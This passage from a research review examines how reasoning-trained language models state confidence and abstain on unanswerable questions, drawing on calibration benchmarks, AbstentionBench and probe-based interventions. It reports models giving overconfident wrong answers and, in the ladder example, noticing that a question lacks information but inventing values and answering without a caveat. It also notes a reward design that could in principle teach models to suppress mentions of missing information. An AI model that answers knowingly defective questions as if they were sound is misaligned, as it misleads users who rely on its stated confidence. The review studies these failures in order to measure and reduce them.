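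On NonambigQA, all three reasoning models were less accurate than their non-reasoning counterparts but had a lower ECE. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, average confidence on NonambigQA was about 89% for GLM-4 and about 78% for GLM-Z1. GLM-Z1's confidence was about 11 points lower than GLM-4's, while its accuracy was only 7 points lower.

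Qwen2.5 gave more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers one of the top two confidence levels. R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range of levels, and its accuracy closely matched its confidence whenever it stated more than 60%. But it rarely stated less than 55%, which does little harm to its calibration on a test where it gets 73% of the answers right but makes severe overconfidence unavoidable on one where it gets 7% right.

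Three of the reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen, GLM-Z1 and OR1-Preview, rarely assessed their confidence even though the prompt told them to. Only four of 100 sampled R1-Distill-Qwen chains contained such an assessment. The researchers therefore added a sentence beginning "Okay, now let's assess my overall thinking process" to the chain and let the model continue from there. To make the comparison fair, they also gave the non-reasoning models a second turn to assess their confidence. The reasoning models were still better calibrated, and the second turn raised GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.084 to 0.150.

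### Levels, numbers and ranking

The result depends on how researchers ask for confidence. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain probability such as "0.95" instead of one of ten levels, calibration generally worsened for both kinds of model, and the reasoning models lost much of their advantage in ECE. On NonambigQA, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.380 and Qwen2.5 had 0.374, while GLM-Z1 did much worse than GLM-4, at 0.306 against 0.217.

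The reasoning models did better on discrimination. With plain probabilities, the reasoning model had the higher AUROC in all four pairs tested, on both sets of trivia questions. The largest gap was on TriviaQA, where EXAONE-Deep scored 0.841 and EXAONE-3.5 scored 0.688. This may be the more useful gain, since consistent overconfidence is easier to correct afterwards than a poor ranking.

With the ten-level format, R1-Distill-Qwen's advantage over Qwen2.5 is mainly a better average level of confidence, whereas with the other format it is mainly a better ranking. Its AUROC on TriviaQA with the ten-level format was only 0.013 higher than Qwen2.5's, and the difference disappeared when the researchers used the random sampling recommended for the model instead of always taking the most probable token. Its ECE was still much lower, at 0.070 against 0.129.

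Yoon and colleagues attribute the non-reasoning model's higher AUROC in three comparisons to the multiple-choice format, and they call the advantage unearned. A non-reasoning model tends to state 95% confidence if the answer it worked out is among the options, and 85% if it has to choose the closest one. Finding its answer among the options gives the model real information about whether it is right, but it would not have that information when answering an open question.

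### Confidence along the chain of thought

The better scores could come from the extra training or from the thinking itself. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) suggests that a model may have to explore possible answers in writing before it can reliably summarize how confident it is. Yoon and colleagues ran three experiments relevant to this question.

In the first, they cut each chain of thought at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and made the model give an answer and a confidence level at each point. They used trivia questions because cutting the chain short has little effect on accuracy for these. The reasoning models' calibration improved fairly steadily as the chain got longer. The non-reasoning models showed no such trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before any reasoning.

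One question was which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. R1-Distill-Qwen gave the correct answer, Cleisthenes, at every point. Its confidence rose when it recalled that Cleisthenes had created the council, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected Pericles.

*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports a similar decline in calibration in a smaller non-reasoning model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. As the model worked through school mathematics problems, the ECE of its token probabilities rose with each step. The researchers compared the confidence at each step with whether the final answer was right, so the result shows how well the model predicts its eventual success, not whether it can judge an individual step.

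In the second experiment, Yoon and colleagues removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning chains and asked the model for a new answer and confidence level. GPT-4.1 deleted hedging phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". Separately, it deleted detours, such as alternatives that the model considered and rejected, leaving only the text that supported the final answer. The table gives the results on TriviaQA.

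| Chain of thought | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedging phrases | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without detours | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No chain of thought | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the detours hurt calibration the most. A chain without them is a one-sided argument for the answer, and it left the model with a slightly higher ECE than no chain at all. The researchers had to force the model to assess its confidence explicitly, and this step made little difference. So the model's confidence seems to depend mainly on what happened while it worked on the question.

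Removing the hedges made the model more overconfident but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It now stated either 95% or 65% confidence almost every time, and its 95% answers were generally right. Hedging seems to lower the model's confidence overall without helping it tell which answers are doubtful. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), a study of 15,282 chains from 15 models, similarly found that thinking training made models acknowledge uncertainty more often, but these acknowledgements often had no relation to whether the answer was right, or accompanied wrong answers.

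GPT-4.1's edits may have influenced these results. The model could probably have answered many of the questions correctly, and it could have made chains that led to wrong answers less convincing, which would raise AUROC. The researchers checked 100 edited chains of each kind and found that more than 90% met their criteria, which were that the right material had been removed and the rest was faithful to the original. With these criteria, they would have missed a subtle difference in how persuasive the chains were.

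The third experiment is the best evidence that thinking matters more than training. Yoon and colleagues gave three non-reasoning models three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's chains of thought and asked them to reason in the same way. Every calibration metric improved for every model on both trivia sets. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, the same as GLM-Z1's, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. The 0.150 came from the two-turn prompt, which had worked badly for GLM-4, but 0.029 is also well below its 0.084 with the ordinary prompt. ECE fell less for the other two models, from 0.135 to 0.091 for Qwen2.5 and from 0.118 to 0.096 for EXAONE-3.5.

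Two studies of models that process images as well as text cast doubt on how general this mechanism is. The first, *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), measured confidence immediately before and after a model expressed doubt in its chain of thought. Confidence moved by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for Qwen3-VL-4B and 49.0% for VL-Calibration-4B. Neither model's confidence fell systematically after it expressed doubt.

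The other study, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), tracked the probability that Qwen3-VL-8B assigned to its eventual answer as it worked on mathematics problems with images. This probability rose at about the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong.

These models are much smaller than those in Yoon and colleagues' main comparison, and the tasks and measures of confidence also differ. Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning models grew with size, so small models may adjust their confidence less when their reasoning expresses doubt. Still, the two studies show that a chain of thought can contain hesitation that the model's confidence does not reflect.

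### Harder facts and fewer refusals

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested one of the same pairs, Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen at 32 billion parameters, and found that the reasoning model was worse calibrated on factual questions. They asked the models to give their confidence as a percentage on questions from SimpleQA and FreshQA. Some FreshQA questions rest on false premises.

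Yoon and colleagues also separated two kinds of reasoning training. The R1-Distill models learned by imitation from 800,000 examples, including 600,000 long chains of thought. Skywork-OR1-32B, which they call OR1-Preview, is the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model trained further with reinforcement learning on mathematics.

Both kinds of training helped on questions that require reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, ECE fell from 0.411 for Qwen2.5 to 0.217 after imitation and 0.174 after reinforcement learning. AUROC rose from 0.603 to 0.798 after imitation and was 0.790 after reinforcement learning. On SimpleQA, ECE rose from 0.623 to 0.702 after imitation and returned to 0.624 after reinforcement learning. AUROC stayed between 0.61 and 0.62, so neither kind of training made the model's stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong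 ones.

DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, did better. Its ECE on SimpleQA was 0.324, compared with 0.515 for DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. Accuracy rose from 21.4% to 29.7%, which accounts for some of the difference, and AUROC rose only from 0.695 to 0.705. The improvement depended on the prompt. When the models stated their confidence in a separate second turn, DeepSeek-R1 had the higher ECE, at 0.551 compared with 0.500 for DeepSeek-V3.

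The reasoning models also answered "I don't know" far less often. Across the two factual tests, Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492 questions, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B declined 76 and Skywork-OR1-32B declined 63. DeepSeek-V3 declined 480, while DeepSeek-R1 declined 81.

Zeng and colleagues calculated calibration only on the questions each model attempted, which complicates the comparison because the reasoning models' scores include many hard questions that their counterparts avoided. Among questions that all three 32-billion-parameter models attempted, accuracy was between 17.1% and 17.5%. ECE was 0.591 for Qwen2.5, 0.640 for R1-Distill-Qwen and 0.600 for Skywork-OR1. Imitation training still worsened calibration somewhat, but the model trained with reinforcement learning had almost the same error as the original.

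On the questions that Qwen2.5 had declined, R1-Distill-Qwen was right only 3.7% of the time, with an ECE of 0.717. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 75%, compared with about 82% on the shared questions. The same calculation gives DeepSeek-R1 an average confidence of about 49% on the questions that DeepSeek-V3 had declined and about 66% on the shared ones. DeepSeek-R1's confidence seems to have partly reflected the greater difficulty of these questions, but the model still answered them and was right only 11.4% of the time.

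Stated confidence may be closely tied to a model's willingness to answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), researchers asked models for an answer and a confidence level, then let them commit to the answer or abstain. Stated confidence tracked this decision more closely than it tracked whether the answer was correct, including in reasoning models. Training that makes a model more willing to answer could therefore raise its stated confidence without improving its sense of what it knows.

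### The same two models under different tests

Both studies tested Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, so their results are directly comparable. Each cell below gives the non-reasoning model's result first and the reasoning model's second.

| Study and test | How the model stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues, TriviaQA | Ten levels | 71.8% / 72.7% | 0.129 / 0.042 | 0.769 / 0.782 |
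| Yoon and colleagues, TriviaQA | Probability | 72.0% / 72.1% | 0.195 / 0.184 | 0.735 / 0.806 |
| Yoon and colleagues, NonambigQA | Ten levels | 51.7% / 49.1% | 0.297 / 0.195 | 0.720 / 0.749 |
| Yoon and colleagues, NonambigQA | Probability | 52.4% / 47.7% | 0.374 / 0.380 | 0.672 / 0.770 |
| Zeng and colleagues, FreshQA | Percentage | 35.2% / 36.3% | 0.438 / 0.483 | 0.732 / 0.769 |
| Zeng and colleagues, SimpleQA | Percentage | 5.3% / 7.3% | 0.623 / 0.702 | 0.615 / 0.611 |

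The two studies disagree much less when the format is the same. With plain numbers, the reasoning model has almost no advantage in ECE on TriviaQA and none on NonambigQA, and its ECE is worse on the harder questions in FreshQA and SimpleQA. The reasoning model has the better AUROC on every dataset except SimpleQA.

Difficulty explains much of the remaining difference between SimpleQA and TriviaQA. If R1-Distill-Qwen never stated less than 55% confidence, its ECE on a test where it gets 7% of answers right would be at least 0.48. SimpleQA's questions are also so obscure that the model rarely knows the answer, so it has little relevant knowledge to reason about. On TriviaQA it knows most of the answers, and considering alternatives can reveal which ones it is unsure of.

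Other differences between the two studies could also matter. Yoon and colleagues forced R1-Distill-Qwen to assess its confidence, but removing that step had little effect in their experiment. They normally took the most probable token at each step, while Zeng and colleagues sampled with some randomness. The number of refusals matters more, because it changes which questions count towards Qwen2.5's score.

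In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a more negative conclusion from a different kind of comparison. They tested four commercial reasoning models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini) on five question sets and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The models often stated confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. Their calibration looked good on two older tests, where all four got more than 90% of the answers right, and poor on SimpleQA, where none reached 40%.

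The models' calibration error tended to be higher on question sets where they were less accurate, as one would expect from models whose confidence barely responds to difficulty. Across the five sets, the correlation between accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) was −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude, the best calibrated of the four. These correlations are rough because there are only five sets per model, but they suggest that Claude adjusted its confidence more than the others did.

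Mei and colleagues tested only reasoning models, so their results cannot show whether reasoning training improved or worsened calibration. They cite the pretrained GPT-4's better calibration on an exam-style test, but that figure comes from token probabilities rather than stated confidence. A reasoning model can be very overconfident and still be less overconfident than its non-reasoning counterpart, as GLM-Z1 was on NonambigQA.

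### Longer thinking and second looks

Yoon and colleagues tested whether any improvement in calibration along a chain of thought continues when the chain is made longer. They added "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop, and found no reliable gain.

Mei and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly, while ECE rose much more. Extra reasoning improved calibration only when it helped the models find the answer.

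Mei and colleagues also looked at the questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero by construction, so ECE equals the model's average confidence in its wrong answers. From low to high effort, it rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. This is direct evidence that longer thinking can raise a model's confidence in its wrong answers. However, they did not report AUROC, so confidence in right answers may have risen by as much or more.

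This could happen through repetition in the reasoning chain. When Zhao and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b think longer about factual questions, the wrong answers it finally gave appeared earlier in the chain and recurred more often. A model that keeps returning to one answer may treat the repetition as evidence for it.

For tasks other than recalling facts, the effect of effort varies:

- *QuantSightBench* (2026) asked models to forecast quantities as ranges that should contain the true value a stated share of the time. More effort generally improved calibration, but GPT-5.1 gained little.
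- *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) also asked for ranges. More effort made them wider, but did not significantly change how often they contained the true value when the researchers pooled all the thinking models.
- *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) used Qwen-3.8 27B to estimate whether AI agents had succeeded at their tasks. Going from low to extra-high effort nearly doubled the text it generated, from about 5,300 tokens to 10,400, but its ECE was 0.08 at both settings and its AUROC rose only from 0.78 to 0.79.
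- *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) used tasks with several valid solutions. Models with long chains lowered their confidence as the tasks became more complex, while models with short chains remained highly confident even as they found a smaller share of the solutions.

Long reasoning chains may work better on tasks with several solutions because each new solution is evidence that the model could be missing others. A trivia question has only one answer, so finding a plausible candidate provides no such evidence.

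*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) is weaker evidence than its title suggests. It varied Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking budget from 0 to 24,576 tokens and measured how accurately the model predicted experts' labels, such as climate scientists' confidence in a statement. On cancer-risk classifications, turning on thinking lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 62.4%. This accuracy measures knowledge of expert judgements, and a model could score badly while being well calibrated about its own answers.

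A model can also review its finished reasoning instead of thinking longer. Mei and colleagues gave a model's chain of thought to the same model in a new session and asked how likely the answer was to be right. One prompt was neutral, a second told the model to look for flaws, and a third also told it to look for flaws but left out the original confidence. The neutral prompt slightly worsened the average ECE, while the two critical prompts improved it, especially on SimpleQA.

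In one case, o3-mini gave 1961, with 75% confidence, as the year of an artwork that Jasper Johns commissioned from Richard Serra. The correct year was 1969. The model's review identified its reasoning as guesses from the artists' biographies, and its stated confidence fell to 20%.

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with 90–95% confidence nearly doubled. On a chemistry question that both o3-mini and Claude got wrong, o3-mini lowered its confidence from 95% to 75% when told to find flaws, while Claude found no significant flaws and raised its confidence from 90% to 95%.

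### Evidence from newer models

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the finding that reasoning models are better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Their stated confidence correlated more strongly with the probability of being right than non-reasoning models' did. Reasoning models also rounded less often, stating a multiple of 5% in 61.1% of cases, compared with 91.4% for non-reasoning models.

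The models still adjusted their confidence too little for difficulty, and their usual overconfidence turned into underconfidence when questions were easy enough. In the LifeEval question set, the researchers varied how close an answer had to be to count as right. With a margin of 20 years, models stated 80.5% confidence on average but were right 92.0% of the time.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for their confidence both before and after they solved a problem. These are estimates of different things, as *CALIBER* (2026) explains. For a question x, confidence before thinking estimates

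P(correct | x)

which is the chance that the model will get the question right. After the model has written a chain of thought z and an answer ŷ, it can estimate

P(correct | x, z, ŷ)

which is the chance that this particular answer is right. The second estimate has more information behind it and should be better. On TriviaQA, however, it was barely better calibrated than the first, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was slightly worse. On logic problems, Claude's calibration became substantially worse after it had solved them. Yoon and colleagues' clear gains on TriviaQA therefore may not carry over to newer models, although this comparison differs from theirs. A model that can already predict whether it knows a fact has less to learn from thinking about it.

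An experiment from November 2026 shows that a frontier model can rank problems fairly well by how likely it is to solve them and still be poorly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open math problems in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine problems, or 10.3%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by stating 50% every time. Its estimates still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It resolved three of the eight problems it gave an 80–89% chance, but only two of the 42 it gave 50–59%.

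## Unanswerable questions and the loss of abstention

Many questions that people ask language models have no right answer, because they leave out a necessary fact, rest on a mistake or concern something nobody knows. The calibration tests above include very few such questions. The best response to one is to point out the problem. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that two open models became much worse at this after reasoning training.

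### What makes a question unanswerable

Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions, some answerable and some not, and tested 20 models. They sorted the unanswerable questions into six kinds.

| Kind | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" | The dose depends on the dog's weight |
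| Unclear intent | "when is the last time we missed the ncaa tournament?" | The user does not name the team |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | Mark Twain wrote it |
| Unknown answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | Nobody has chosen the host yet |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative inventor alive? | It depends on the criteria |
| Stale information | What is the current audience score of a television series? | The score may have changed since the model's training |

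Three of the datasets are altered versions of well-known mathematics and science tests. The researchers took problems that give background before the final question and deleted that background.

They defined abstention broadly. Saying "I don't know", asking for clarification, correcting a false premise and adding explicit caveats to an answer all count. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, read each final answer without the chain of thought and judged whether it was an abstention. This gives two scores:

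recall = unanswerable questions on which the model abstains / all unanswerable questions

precision = unanswerable questions on which the model abstains / all questions on which it abstains

A model with low recall answers questions it should decline, and one with low precision declines questions it could answer. Precision was close to 1 for most models on most datasets, so the researchers focused on recall. The judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of responses. Its prompt included the correct label for each question, which may have influenced its verdicts, though the label was included for every model.

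### The drop after reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. The table also shows two sizes of Tülu 3 immediately before and after RLVR. The figures are averages across the datasets.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 81% | 46% |
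| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B | 80% | 43% |
| Tülu 3 70B, before RLVR | 79% | 67% |
| Tülu 3 70B, after RLVR | 79% | 66% |
| Tülu 3 8B, before RLVR | 74% | 53% |
| Tülu 3 8B, after RLVR | 75% | 51% |

The two reasoning models lost 20 and 28 percentage points of recall. The paper reports the average as a 24% drop, but the models lost 30% and 39% of their original recall. Recall also fell on mathematics and science questions, the main subjects of reasoning training. It sometimes fell without a gain in accuracy. On two sets of school word problems, Llama 3.3 was already more than 97% accurate, and its reasoning version was slightly less accurate and abstained far less often.

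Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding only correct answers teaches models to answer everything, but their figures give this limited support. The two models with the large losses learned to reason by imitating example chains of thought, while Tülu lost only one or two points in its RLVR stage. That stage did not teach Tülu to write long chains, though, so it does not fully test the idea. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%.

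The test format may also have contributed to the drop. The researchers added "Final Answer:" after s1.1's chain of thought, as a cue to give a definite answer. The instruction-tuned models received no such cue.

### Longer thinking and discarded doubts

To test the effect of longer reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues stopped s1.1's reasoning after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and made it answer. Accuracy rose with the limit, but abstention recall did not improve on the altered GSM8K problems and fell on another set of word problems. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed a similar pattern on the harder questions, but on the word problems it usually stopped reasoning early, so the limit had little effect.

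The results for o1 were mixed. On the altered GPQA questions, its recall was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On the other two sets tested, its recall varied by no more than three points across effort levels.

The chains of thought often contain doubts that the final answer omits. One altered question asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding when it is 3 metres above the ground, but gives neither the ladder's length nor the speed of its base. The chain of thought from s1.1 contains several mentions of the missing length and a suggestion that the user may have forgotten it. The model then tried lengths of 5 and 6 metres, worked backwards from the multiple-choice options, and answered 6√2 without a caveat.

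When the judge read the chains as well as the final answers, recall rose but precision fell, because the models also expressed doubts about questions they could answer. A user therefore can't treat every doubt in a chain as a reason to reject the answer.

A better system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, helped more. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote one that told the model to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to question requests that were nonsensical, underspecified or mistaken. This raised recall for both reasoning and ordinary models without a significant loss of precision. They doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying weakness, but the gain suggests that some failures reflect a model's default behaviour rather than an inability to detect the problem.

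### Noticing the defect and answering anyway

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that reasoning models often recognize a defective question and still fail to abstain. They gave five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters unanswerable mathematics problems, such as ones with a key fact deleted, and instructed them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. On the test set, the models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems.

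The models failed in two ways. Sometimes they invented the missing detail and solved the resulting problem, and sometimes they repeated the same reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit. The weakest model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, abstained on 17% of the problems, invented an answer to 28% and ran out of tokens on 55%, so most of its failures wasted computation rather than producing false claims.

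To find out what the models had recognized, Liu and colleagues interrupted failed chains and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular chains, the model answered "I don't know" at least once. When asked to explain why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason, but this is weaker evidence because the request itself reveals that something is wrong.

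They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems. By the end of the reasoning chain, most of the probes were right more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a model may already have written by then that information is missing, so the probes could partly be detecting what is in the text. Together the results show that the information needed to abstain is often available during reasoning. They don't show that the model has internally classified the problem as unanswerable and then suppressed that conclusion.

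Liu and colleagues used the probe to intervene during reasoning. After each segment, the probe estimates the probability that the problem is unanswerable. Once the probability passes a threshold, the system inserts a warning that information may be missing, tells the model to stop and say "I don't know" if its reasoning depends on anything unstated, and cuts the reasoning short. The table shows results on 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems.

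| Model | Abstention on unanswerable problems, before / after | Accuracy on answerable problems, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% / 60.9% | 62.0% / 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% / 73.9% | 69.7% / 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% / 74.3% | 70.4% / 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% / 75.3% | 60.9% / 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% / 78.2% | 66.6% / 65.0% |

The warning matters more than the early stop. Cutting the reasoning short without a warning raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B's share of invented answers from 28% to 33%.

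A later test was much less favourable. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) trained new probes for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and applied the same method. Their prompt already told the model to stop and abstain as soon as it found that information was missing. Abstention was 79.4% without the intervention and 79.2% with it, and with the intervention the model wrongly declined 33% of answerable questions. The test covered only one model, and the researchers were comparing the method with their own, but the result suggests that much of the original gain came from a forceful instruction, which a developer could put in the prompt.

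### Rewarding models for stopping sooner

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested seven reasoning models from six families on questions from AbstentionBench and on word problems with one quantity removed. Every model was worse at abstaining than at answering. The models' chains of thought were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, even though a model can report that a fact is missing without solving the problem.

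The researchers then compared six reasoning models with their instruction-tuned versions. Overall, the instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning models were worse. The models wrote their answers freely, so the "Final Answer:" cue cannot explain this result.

On unanswerable questions, the reasoning models typically first mentioned missing information within the first quarter of the chain. Tsvilodub and colleagues designed a reward, called SURE, to discourage the reasoning that follows:

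r = 0.5 + 0.5 · acc − 0.5 · (n − k) / n

Here acc is 1 for a correct answer or an appropriate abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the chain, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If no sentence does, the last term is zero. Suppose a model first mentions the missing information in sentence 10 and correctly abstains. It earns 0.625 if the chain has 40 sentences and 0.917 if it has 12.

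A wrong response can never earn more than 0.5, so brevity cannot outweigh correctness. However, a model that answers an unanswerable question earns 0.5 if its chain never mentions the missing information, but only 0.125 if it mentions it in sentence 10 of 40. In principle, this could teach a model not to mention missing information. The researchers found no sign that models delayed their first mention of it, which stayed in about the same place in the smaller models and moved earlier in the largest.

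They trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on a mixture of about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. Abstention recall rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points according to the paper's main text, or 14.7% according to its abstract. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. Reasoning chains on unanswerable questions shrank from 1,261 tokens to 591.

The improvement in abstention does not seem to come from the brevity term. The researchers also trained the models with a reward for accuracy alone, which also credits appropriate abstention, and with a reward for accuracy plus a simple length penalty. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter models on AbstentionBench. The first figure in each cell is for subjective and false-premise questions, and the second is for all other kinds.

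| Training reward | Abstention recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 46% / 69% | 64% / 72% |
| SURE | 61% / 77% | 66% / 72% |
| Accuracy alone | 73% / 85% | 56% / 69% |
| Accuracy and length penalty | 73% / 84% | 57% / 64% |

Rewarding accuracy alone raised recall more than SURE did, but also led to more errors or refusals on answerable questions. On the word problems, it matched or beat SURE's recall in three of the four models, and there it also preserved accuracy better. The main improvement therefore seems to come from including unanswerable questions in training and rewarding models for declining to answer them. SURE's clearest benefit is that it roughly halves the amount of reasoning on those questions.

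### A different failure from overconfidence

Suppose a user asks a question that may or may not have a definite answer. The probability that a model's answer is right is

P(right) = P(an answer exists) × P(right | an answer exists)

A model's confidence in an answer should equal the probability that the question is answerable multiplied by the probability that the answer is correct given that the question is answerable. If a model is 90% sure of its calculation but there is an even chance that the problem lacks a necessary fact, it should have only 45% confidence in its answer. A model that misses a defect in the question misjudges the first probability, and one that is overconfident about a well-posed question misjudges the second.

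Ordinary calibration tests contain only questions with answers, so the first factor is always 1 and the tests can't detect errors in it. Most reasoning training also uses only answerable questions, so a model loses no reward by assuming that every problem has a solution. Filling in a missing value may even help it with badly worded problems.

The two factors also require different abilities. A model needs information about its own memory to judge whether it can recall a poet's birthplace, but it only needs to check the question to detect that a problem omits the length of a ladder. Training can therefore improve one ability without the other. Yoon and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen was better calibrated on trivia than Qwen2.5. By contrast, s1.1 lost 28 points of abstention recall. Both started from Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters, but their training differed, so these results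 do not show both effects in a single model.

A test from October 2026 comes closer. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research, each with "I abstain from answering" as an option. They then replaced the correct option with another false one and asked the questions again. The table shows five of the models, with the shares of right and wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

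| Model | Correct option present: right / wrong / abstained | Correct option removed: wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% / 3% / 63% | 26% / 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% / 19% / 36% | 53% / 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40% / 19% / 41% | 53% / 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% / 38% / 6% | 90% / 10% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% / 42% / 0% | 98% / 2% |

When the correct option was present, Astra answered only 37% of the questions but got about 92% of those right, so it was good at selecting questions it could answer correctly. When the correct option was removed, it still chose a false one on 26% of the questions. Its abstention rate rose by only 11 points, even though it had chosen the correct option on 34% of the questions when that option was available.

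Removing the correct option raised abstention by an average of 5 points across the eight models. Only the increases for Astra and Fable 5.1 remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. No expert checked the questions. The multiple-choice format may also encourage models to pick the closest option, so the results may not carry over to open questions.

The two abilities probably overlap, because a general willingness to decline helps with both. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with partial credit for abstaining. Its F1 score on AbstentionBench, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.472 to 0.677 as they prompted it to be more cautious. An instruction-tuned Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.590. But on a test where half the questions are unanswerable,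 a model that declined every question would score 0.667, so the higher F1 score is weak evidence that the model had learned to identify defective questions.

Tests with nonsense questions suggest that developers can train models to notice defects in a question. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models from every developer accepted such questions at least half the time until the second half of 2025, when newer Claude models began to reject more than 70% of them. Arena, which compares AI models, reports that the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models did far better than all others on 100 nonsense questions. Extended reasoning made detection worse for most model families outside Anthropic.

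## OpenAI's o3 and tests that reward guessing

In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly available facts about people, o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions and o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1, according to the models' system card, a report on safety testing (OpenAI, 2025). The table also includes SimpleQA results. Its last two columns are calculated from the published rates, assuming that these are shares of all questions.

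| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Right among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 52% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 49% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 20% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world. It attributed o3's result to the model making more claims overall, both right and wrong. This fits the PersonQA results, where o3 answered 92% of the questions and o1 answered 63%. The share of right answers was 12 percentage points higher for o3, and the share of wrong answers was 17 points higher. If the two models did equally well on the questions that o1 answered, o3 was right on about 41% of the additional questions it answered.

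This explains where the errors came from but not why o3 had become more likely to answer. OpenAI wrote that finding the cause would take more research. The result drew many headlines, but Willison (2025), an AI blogger, doubted that it deserved them because PersonQA is an internal test and OpenAI seemed to have shared few details of it.

The comparison is also poor evidence about reasoning training, because o1 is a reasoning model too. It had the lowest hallucination rate of the three on both tests.

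### Which kinds of training lower accuracy

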